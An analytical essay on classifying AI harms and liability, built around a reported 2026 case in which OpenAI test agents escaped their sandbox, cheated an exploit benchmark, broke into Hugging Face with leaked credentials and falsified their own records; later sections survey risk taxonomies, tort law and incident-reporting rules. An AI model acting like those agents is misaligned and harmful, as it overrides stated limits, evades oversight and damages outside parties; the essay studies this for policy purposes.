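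One can also describe what each party knew instead of giving a single answer. This is harder to fit in a headline, but it takes only a sentence and separates cases that the other answers fail to distinguish. If a careful developer's agent knowingly risks a city's power supply and causes a blackout, the blackout is an accident on the developer's part but not on the agent's. If the developer had read a report that the agent took such risks, it would still be true to call the blackout an accident in the sense that the company did not want it. But the city's residents had probably assumed that already, and they would learn more from hearing about the report.

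## How the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 were described and explained

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and most of them were trying to find out how to cheat on the test.

Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face attack left unusually good evidence because the agents wrote down much of their reasoning and sent each other tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described their findings from the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,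 reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another research organisation. Together, the two reports give evidence about what the agents foresaw and what people at the company had been told.

### A test that some agents could not pass

Each task in the test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness that it must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, without direct internet access. It also switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

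Many of the tasks have no honest solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the weakness the agent is supposed to use. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but within a few hours more than fifty were posting there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had joined.

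The agents almost immediately found a way to produce the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. Although OpenAI had not installed such a check, the agents spent the next few days trying to fool it.

The attack grew out of that effort. Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used these and flaws in the company's software to get into its internal systems. In under thirteen hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories, some other private data and many passwords.

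Carlsmith expected people to contain systems that do not resist them. Hugging Face did so within about two days, shutting the agents out on 13 July, and disclosed the breach on the 16th. But OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The incident was a serious break-in but nowhere near a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and as far as either report shows, the agents left Hugging Face's public services running. The case is good evidence of how such agents reason about a limit that keeps them from passing a test, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if lives were at stake. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do anything worse.

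### What the agents knew

Early coverage made the agents sound oblivious. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that "the AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The August investigation contradicted the first of these statements. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no agent that believed the attack was part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

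Carreira may still have been right, since an intruder can know he is trespassing and still take care not to cause damage. One agent held a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but left them alone on ethical grounds while continuing to use its stolen credentials. Another proposed emailing a researcher from a hijacked account to ask for access to a dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. At least one agent recognised the operation as malicious and stayed out of it.

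These agents therefore differ a little from the hypothetical agent that gives other people's losses no weight. They gave some harms some weight, but rarely enough to change what they did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, allowing more than one motive per agent.

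| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not check these labels closely, so small differences mean little. But none of the listed motives is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. The test that Ward and colleagues proposed leads to the same conclusion, because most of these agents would have had no reason to break in if the scorer's code had been on a public page. The agent that organised much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once the others found no connection to their test, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

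However, the agents broke into those servers deliberately, as a means to an end, so it would be wrong to call the break-in a side effect. They disregarded the harm to the company and their lack of permission, and "reckless" describes that attitude fairly well.

"Just completing a task" does not describe everything the agents did. Two-thirds of those in the table sought access that might be useful later, and Carlsmith counts gaining unauthorised capabilities as power-seeking. Some had also drifted away from their own tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's notes: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others deliberately ended their own runs, with little hope of passing, because the way the run ended might teach other agents something about the scorer that would help them cheat on their tasks.

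Dragan had warned that a system which knows people would object has a reason to hide what it is doing. These agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. In one of the exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the description "isolated diagnostics".

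Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and more text than they could read in years, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour was deceptive. That bias would make the agents look more innocent than they were. Human readers, who know that the agents broke the rules, may err in the other direction. Neither bias goes far in explaining a note in which an agent states the limit and then decides to cross it.

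### What people at OpenAI knew

In the two months before the attack, agents inside OpenAI repeatedly went beyond their permitted limits. The following dates come from the company's own reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and going online without permission |
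| 26–27 June | Took administrator's control of the store and scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alarm to ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | Approved the restart |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
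| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alarm, found the link to Hugging Face and began shutting the tests down |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". "Missed" suggests negligence, while "failed to act on" suggests something closer to recklessness.

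The advice of 27 June looks like a failure to act, because responders had already connected the alarm to agents that were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The response to the crash in early July is harder to classify, because the people who dealt with it revoked credentials, rebuilt the store and told its manufacturer about the flaw. But OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling that incident. Somebody at the company had known about the board for at least a week, and more probably since May, so the knowledge seems not to have reached the people who most needed it.

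To call anyone reckless in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, one would also have to show that they knew of the danger to outsiders. Staff clearly knew that the agents were breaking rules inside OpenAI, but the published evidence does not show whether anyone involved in the restart thought the agents might attack another company. Negligence is easier to support, particularly since the repairs held for less than two days. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and agents were using it to reach the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

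Earlier training decisions also mattered. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had unintentionally rewarded it for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to post a message with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

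Amodei and colleagues described the same mechanism in 2016, though their example was a cleaning robot rather than a computer. OpenAI found that such probing had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model, but it apparently learned this only after the attack. The general problem could hardly have surprised the company, which describes reward hacking as long-standing and illustrates it with the old boat-racing example.

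Nearly all of this evidence about people comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its response, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

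After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined both the car's software and the company that had put it on the road. In this case, outsiders examined the agents, but OpenAI examined its own conduct. Readers can check what an agent wrote when it joined the attack, but they have only OpenAI's account of what its staff understood on 27 June. METR wants broader investigations. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and to have the most serious ones examined for the "motives" behind them and for how training and deployment produced those motives. Such investigations would still leave out the on-call staff, unless "deployment" covers the people who decide whether to stop a run.

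### The words people chose

OpenAI usually called the attack an "incident". In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. The technical report described the models' actions as "unintended" and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* called the event a "warning shot" and referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

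These descriptions are accurate but incomplete. No human directed the attack, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. But they describe the people only by what they did not intend, which was never much in doubt. When the technical report turns to their conduct, it says that with hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Making the signals the subject of that sentence may slightly affect whom readers blame, judging by the experiments on crash reports.

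In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and misleading messages between agents. Its own account undermines "unexpected". ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the model to persist. An internal team had seen the messages in May, and responders had seen them again in June. Perhaps nobody had put the three together, but the company had chosen or had a chance to notice each one.

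Whether the behaviour was "rare" depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. If there were at least 20,000 agents in all, that is no more than 6%. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, and so had the opportunity to join it, more than 90% did. Agents that find such a board may be unusually stubborn or unusually stuck, so one can't infer that nine in ten agents in general would attack a company if shown how.

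Journalists differed on whether to focus on the agents or the company running them. Fortune (2026) called the attack a "rogue AI incident", and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* put the agents in its headline. Both wordings fit what the agents did, but they could let a hurried reader forget the company's role. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) instead emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. A faster response would have limited the damage, but those gaps do not explain why hundreds of agents tried to break in.

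The word "accidental" came from a commentator, Willison (2026), whose *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reconstructed events from a talk that OpenAI had given at a security conference. The phrase "accidental attack" makes sense if "attack" describes what the agents did and "accidental" describes OpenAI's part in it. Otherwise it sounds contradictory, because nobody breaks into a company's servers by accident. The phrase is close to right for a careful developer with a reckless agent, but less apt for a developer whose staff had found the same kind of agents in control of an internal system a week before.

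### Who answered for it

OpenAI did several things that a responsible company would do. It told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it discovered it, and told the public the next day. It let outsiders read transcripts that many companies would have kept private. It restricted access to the experimental model and stopped all training related to it. It also promised that serious alarms from its monitors would now reach staff at any hour, and that staff would be expected to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within thirty minutes.

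Hugging Face did not publicly press the question of who was to blame, at least at first. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's July statement that he was grateful for the collaboration and that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

Accepting the cost of repairs does not mean accepting fault. OpenAI presents its findings as lessons for "the entire AI industry" and says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early signs. It refers to the people involved as "on-call response staff" and "leaders", but it names and quotes the agents and times their actions to the minute. This is partly because agents leave better records than people do, but it also means that the account gives the most detail about the actors nobody can hold responsible. The result could be the reverse of Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for the failures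 of automated systems they had little control over. Here, the agents could take the blame instead of people.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Someone could attribute the attack to a hole in the sandbox, the model's behavior, decisions at OpenAI, or the pressure on AI companies to move fast. The table lists what OpenAI might have done differently and how good the evidence is that each change would have helped.

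| What OpenAI could have done | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Closed the holes it knew about in the package store | It did, and agents found another way out within two days |
| Removed the 198 tasks that no model had solved | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them |
| Given the agents the instructions and software that its public coding product uses | In preliminary tests, agents compromised outside systems less than 1% as often |
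| Had another model review risky commands first | In preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
| Monitored the agents' reasoning during tests | OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Kept the tests paused after 5 July | The attack came from runs that started on 7 July or later |

The agents could not have reached Hugging Face without flaws in the package store, some of them previously unknown. Those flaws explain how the agents got out of the sandbox, but not why they were looking for a way out. When OpenAI closed one route, they found another. No single mistake in the sandbox's settings accounts for what happened. A far stronger sandbox might have held, which is why OpenAI is now building one with several independent barriers.

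More evidence supports the explanation based on the model's behaviour. Training had rewarded similar conduct, the behaviour had become more common as training went on, and the agents' notes show that they chose it. Agents running on a different internal model also behaved this way on 19 July, when they found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package store.

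The impossible tasks clearly contributed to the attack. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. This does not prove that removing them would have prevented the attack, since some may just be very hard, and an agent can get stuck on a hard task too. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed each agent. An engineer could reasonably conclude that these agents need an acceptable way to give up.

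METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made hardly any difference. OpenAI found that its public product's instructions and surrounding software together cut the rate at which agents compromised outside systems by a factor of more than a hundred. The two tests measured different things, and OpenAI's results are preliminary and self-reported. If they hold up, though, the agents' recklessness depended heavily on conditions that people had set. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its hacking filters, because the test could not have measured hacking with them on. It is less obvious why measuring an agent's skill would require leaving out an instruction to stay within bounds.

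This makes it hard to separate the model's behaviour from the company's decisions. People chose the training tasks, the test, the size of each agent's budget and the instructions, and they decided to continue in June and restart in July. The role of the July restart is the most certain, because the runs that produced the attack would not have happened during a longer pause. It is unclear how much longer the pause would have needed to be. A pause helps only if somebody uses it to find out what the agents were doing, which OpenAI says the people in charge had not understood.

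There is much less evidence about competition. OpenAI said in July that it was tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which confirms that security and speed were in conflict once the damage was done. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would want to know whether rivals' progress had made the company reluctant to slow its research earlier. The similar incidents at other companies are consistent with competitive pressure, since firms under the same pressure might take the same shortcuts, but they are equally consistent with similar training methods producing similar agents. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know what staff said to one another when they let the June run continue and when they approved the restart ten days later. OpenAI reports both decisions but doesn't give the reasons for them.

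## Other ways to sort the risks, and what each implies for law and policy

Someone who blames the Hugging Face attack on a leaky sandbox will want a stronger sandbox, while someone who blames the July restart will want rules about who may restart a test. Categories of risk could likewise steer research money and laws towards one kind of remedy. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to accident and misuse, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the choice among them as "fairly subjective". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) argues that a set of categories is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful remedies. It gives the example of sorting every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would do neither.

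### Sorting by who is accountable

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at Berkeley, classify harms to whole societies by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. They adapt the fault tree, a safety engineering method that works back from a failure through a series of branches so that no possibility is missed. Their version has five yes-or-no questions, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

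| Question about the people who created the AI | Type, if the answer is no | Remedies that Critch and Russell suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility | Regulation like that of food and drugs, and an institution that watches how algorithms interact worldwide |
| Did they expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected | Professional standards, and systems that limit their own impact |
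| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | Research on making AI serve its users and everyone else it affects |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | Audits, industry-wide standards, and systems that auditors can understand |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Software that outsiders cannot take apart and alter |

Five yeses lead to state weaponisation, for which the suggestions include AI tools that help governments negotiate.

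Diffusion of responsibility covers harm from AI that many people built or used with no one primarily in charge. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from several companies reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. In a slower, hypothetical example from Critch and Russell, employers use a free program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. The people it flags struggle to find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same program and watch the unemployed more closely, and each new arrest makes the program's next prediction look more justified.

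A company in that story could behave reasonably and never see the pattern. Critch and Russell therefore want someone to monitor the whole system. They suggest that companies could report their use of computing power, much as they report money or controlled substances.

This type is narrower than structural risk. In the hypothetical race between five developers, competition made them all rush, but anyone could identify the firm that launched first. That firm would therefore count as accountable under the tree, and the next question would be what the firm had expected.

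Wilful indifference comes closest to what Krueger had in mind. In the story that illustrates it, a technology company runs software that automatically tests changes to its product and keeps whatever attracts more users. The software ends up gaining users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them brings in outside auditors, who find no fault because they can't make sense of the software, and no rule requires the company to make it intelligible.

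The story gives a good reason to connect this type of risk with audits. Better training methods would change little at a company that likes its results, and an audit helps only if the auditors can understand what they are examining.

The label "wilful indifference" is harsher than the question that leads to it, though. A developer who expects a substantial risk and has an excellent reason to take it gets the same label as one who doesn't care. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the two would be treated differently, because taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. Critch and Russell begin their paper with a 2023 statement, signed by AI executives among others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Read literally, the tree might class any disaster at those executives' companies as wilful indifference. Signing a warning about AI in general is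 weaker evidence than a report about one's own product, but it makes it harder for a signatory to claim that a disaster was "worse than expected".

Critch and Russell's decision tree classifies harms partly by what the developers expected, but doesn't consider what the AI system itself foresaw. If careful developers release an agent that knowingly sacrifices other people's interests, the harm is classed as "worse than expected". If the developers had read a tester's warning before the release, it is classed as "wilful indifference". Notes showing what the agent foresaw would not change either classification. The tree also puts careful and negligent developers in the same category, since neither expected the harm.

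### Accidental and internal causes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by their cause. It calls the causes of malicious use intentional and those of an AI race structural. It divides what Amodei and colleagues had called accidents into those with "accidental" causes, which arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that develop it, and those with "internal" causes, which arise from the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

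The accidental risks include a model that leaks to the public, a company that neglects safety research and managers who suppress their staff's concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. As a safety engineer would, they recommend internal and external audits, several layers of defence, strong information security and a better safety culture. The internal risks come from systems that pursue flawed objectives to extremes, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive the people in charge. For these, they mainly recommend technical research.

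Separating the two makes it harder to mistake one remedy for the other. Even an excellent safety department cannot make a model honest if nobody knows how to. Better training methods, in turn, won't help a company whose managers ignore alarms. But many disasters would belong in both categories. Filing the Tempe crash under only one would leave out either Uber's software or its lack of a safety department.

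The "malicious use" heading also includes some recklessness. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that wishes nobody harm and publishes an AI system with biological skills because it might save lives, though somebody could use it to design a weapon. When several teams have such a system, the least cautious one decides for everyone. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Persuading nine of the teams to refrain would still leave a 10% chance, so Hendrycks and colleagues favour restricting access to the most dangerous models.

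They also list legal liability for developers under malicious use, and not among their main suggestions for organisational accidents. This is slightly odd, because a developer usually has more control over its own mistakes than over a stranger's crimes. The threat of damages should therefore do at least as much to prevent accidents as to prevent misuse.

### How many risks are intentional?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 published frameworks, including the two above. It classifies 1,480 of them by which entity caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

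| What they coded | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| **Entity:** a human decision or action | 38% |
| **Entity:** an AI system's decision or action | 42% |
| **Entity:** other, including interactions and unclear cases | 20% |
| **Intent:** intentional | 35% |
| **Intent:** unintentional | 35% |
| **Intent:** not clearly specified | 30% |
| **Timing:** before deployment | 13% |
| **Timing:** after deployment | 62% |
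| **Timing:** both, or not specified | 25% |

Roughly as many entries in researchers' lists describe intended harm as unintended harm, and nearly a third either leave intent unspecified or allow for both. A danger that twenty frameworks mention counts twenty times, and the shares don't measure how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is.

The definition of "intentional" is also broader than the word suggests. Slattery and colleagues call an outcome of pursuing a goal "intentional" if it is expected and "unintentional" if it is not. Kagan's getaway driver would therefore count as injuring the pedestrian intentionally.

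Slattery and colleagues followed the wording of each source instead of inferring what its authors meant. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

The most common combination was a human intentionally causing a risk after deployment, at 18%. An AI system doing so unintentionally came next, at 14%. These are close to the familiar ideas of misuse and accident. Unintentional risks from human decisions, where one would expect to find most negligence, made up only about 9% across all stages. Perhaps such risks are less varied, but the frameworks may also attribute them to the AI system. An entry such as "the model behaves unpredictably in new conditions" could equally read "the company did not test the model in new conditions", and the two versions would be coded differently.

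That matters because Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use the codes to choose their tools. For example, regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems through technical standards. This approach is reasonable for risks with a single source, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, citing Leveson, that many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI systems. They also acknowledge that the frameworks they reviewed rarely include much detail on how this happens.

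### One launch, four classifications

The schemes each classify differently the decision of the head of product who read a tester's report that her agent sometimes harmed outsiders, and launched it anyway to keep up with a competitor.

| Scheme | Where the harm belongs | What it suggests doing first |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 accident framing | A negative side effect | Change what the agent is trained to maximise |
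| TASRA | Wilful indifference, if the harm is large enough | Audit the company and set standards for the industry |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Internal for the agent, accidental for the company, structural for the race | Fund research on control, improve safety culture, or coordinate with rivals |
| The AI Risk Repository | An AI system's decision or a human's, depending on the wording | Set technical standards or train staff |

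These remedies are compatible, and a sensible government might want all of them. The category mostly affects which remedy people think of first, but that still matters when time and money are short. A ministry that classifies the case as a technical failure will probably ask engineers to respond, and the engineers may never ask to see the tester's report.

There is little evidence that the way risks are categorized changes policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that the split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" influences which risks governments and firms prioritize and which remedies they develop. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had an AI model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's concerns. The model classified 95.4% of the papers it scored as disengaged. Ethics researchers had long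 studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. These findings are good evidence that the two fields work separately, but they don't show that more contact between them would have led to different laws.

People who write safety standards can sometimes avoid choosing a taxonomy of risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues dangers and precautions for engineers to use as a checklist. It groups the entries only to make them easier to find, and leaves readers to adopt whatever taxonomy suits them. An engineer who works through the whole list will reach "test the agent on other people's data" whether or not anyone has called the danger an accident. A court can't ignore whether the harm was an accident, because who pays often depends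 on the defendant's state of mind.

### Negligence and strict liability

In most ordinary cases, a victim who sues over unintended harm has to prove negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sees an advantage in applying this rule to AI, because doing so shifts attention from the technology to the people who design, test and maintain it. A court would want to know, for example, what testers found and who read their reports.

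Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and dynamite blasting that hits you with rubble. American law applies the rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI is similar.

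A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. An agent earns its developer £4 for every job, before any spending on safety. Without precautions, each job causes an average of £10 of damage to outsiders. Precautions costing £1 a job would cut that to £5. A court would expect any reasonable developer to take them, since they save five times what they cost.

- Negligence, without precautions: £4 − £10 = −£6 for the developer
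- Negligence, with precautions: £4 − £1 = £3 for the developer, while outsiders lose £5
- Strict liability, with precautions: £4 − £1 − £5 = −£2 for the developer

Under either rule, the developer has a reason to take the precautions. But under negligence, once it has taken them, it earns £3 on each job while other people lose £5, so their losses grow as it sells more jobs. Under strict liability, it would have to find a safer method, raise its price or stop. If customers valued the work enough to pay £2 more, it could compensate the people it harmed and at least break even.

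Strict liability makes the word "accident" matter less because the developer can have to pay even if the harm was an accident. Neither side needs to argue about whether the developer could have foreseen the harm or was careless. In a negligence case, "nobody could have foreseen this" may be a complete defence, so the lawyers will argue about foresight much as Krueger and his critics did. AI makes that argument harder to settle. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that agents produce outcomes their developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. A developer can present that as an excuse, and a victim can reply that releasing something so unpredictable was itself careless.

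Under strict liability, a victim still has to show that the agent caused the harm, and that the harm came from whatever makes the activity dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian, the victim has to prove negligence, as in any other road accident, because the explosives played no part in the injury. A court would also have to accept that running an AI agent is abnormally dangerous. That may get harder as more companies use agents, because common use counts against such a finding.

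Europe is taking a middle course. A 2024 directive extends product liability to software, and EU countries must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, but will have to prove that the product was defective. Defectiveness depends partly on how much safety people are entitled to expect, so expectations still matter, though they are the public's rather than the developer's.

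Liability law must also determine which company should pay. In *Addressing the Liability Gap in AI Accidents*, Vasudevan (2023) describes a "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is spread across several organisations and automated processes. She recommends strict liability with no-fault insurance for high-risk systems, so that victims need not work out where the fault lies. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022), a law and economics study, considers which rule would suit each party and warns that European policymakers might choose inefficient rules. For example, a developer can change an agent's training, but only the customer decides whether to give it an administrator's password. If the developer always paid, the customer would have less reason to be careful with the password.

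Strict liability has a drawback for people who want an explanation as well as money. A developer that owes damages regardless of fault has good reason to settle quickly, and the tester's report may never become public. Criminal prosecutors and official investigators would still need to know who had read it.

The word "accident" also matters for insurance. Standard American business policies cover harm from an "occurrence", which they define as an accident, and exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. A developer that tells the public a disaster was an accident may have to persuade its insurer of the same thing. The insurer will want to know whether anyone read the report, because that could show the developer expected the harm.

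### Harms that no company could pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it has to lose. Suppose a developer worth £10 billion plans a launch with a 0.01% chance of doing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 million, so society would want the company to spend nearly that much, if necessary, to remove the danger. But the company can't lose more than £10 billion, so its own expected loss is only £1 million. Strict liability wouldn't close this 99% gap, because the company would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage, even if nobody had to prove fault.

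Weil's longer 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens. When a company's AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that did not happen. Suppose the launch above also has a 10% chance of a minor incident with the same cause. If the court added £990 million in damages for such an incident, the company's expected loss would rise by £99 million to the full £100 million. £990 million is an enormous bill for a minor incident, but a company worth £10 billion could pay it.

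This ingenious scheme would make companies pay for near misses while there was still time to learn from them. But it depends on judges or juries estimating the probability of something that has never happened. If they thought the chance of disaster was 0.001% when it was really 0.01%, the extra damages would be about a tenth of what they should be. Companies would also have a strong motive to hide near misses, and the scheme wouldn't cover a catastrophe that came without any.

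Another possibility is compulsory insurance, which Vasudevan recommends for high-risk systems. An insurer with its own money at risk might demand tests before covering a launch. But she warns that cover may encourage companies to take more risks, and no insurer could pay a trillion pounds either. American nuclear operators buy individual cover and then share the cost of a large accident among themselves, but even that arrangement has a limit.

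These limits strengthen the case for acting before harm occurs, by fining companies that skip their tests or refusing to approve a launch. A regulator can do either without proving what anyone intended.

### What companies have to report

The best-known rules about reporting incidents mostly define an incident by the harm, whether it came from an accident or misuse.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments borrow, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harms such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, or damage to property or the environment. "Use" covers fraud committed with an AI system, and "malfunction" covers a self-driving car misreading the road. Events that could plausibly have led to such harms are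 "hazards", which include near misses.

The EU's AI Act similarly defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report such incidents does not depend on the company's intent. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them without undue delay. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies must normally report serious incidents involving those systems within fifteen days, or within ten after a death.

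California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within fifteen days. Three of the four kinds of incident are defined by their results: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

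The remaining kind depends on what the AI system does. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Neither provision depends on what the developer intended. But those crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, so someone applying the law may have to consider whether the system had something like intent.

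Whether the attack on Hugging Face would have to be reported depends on these details. Neither August report mentions a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion of damage, so under SB 53 the attack would probably have to qualify as deception. The agents' falsified records might count, since the test was of hacking and not of honesty, but lawyers could argue about whether the scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Under the European definition, the difficult question is whether copying private code and passwords is serious harm to property. A law that required developers to report any unauthorised entry into another company's systems would avoid both arguments. If it also covered a developer's own systems, it would include cases like the ones inside OpenAI in June.

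### Accidents as an ordinary business problem

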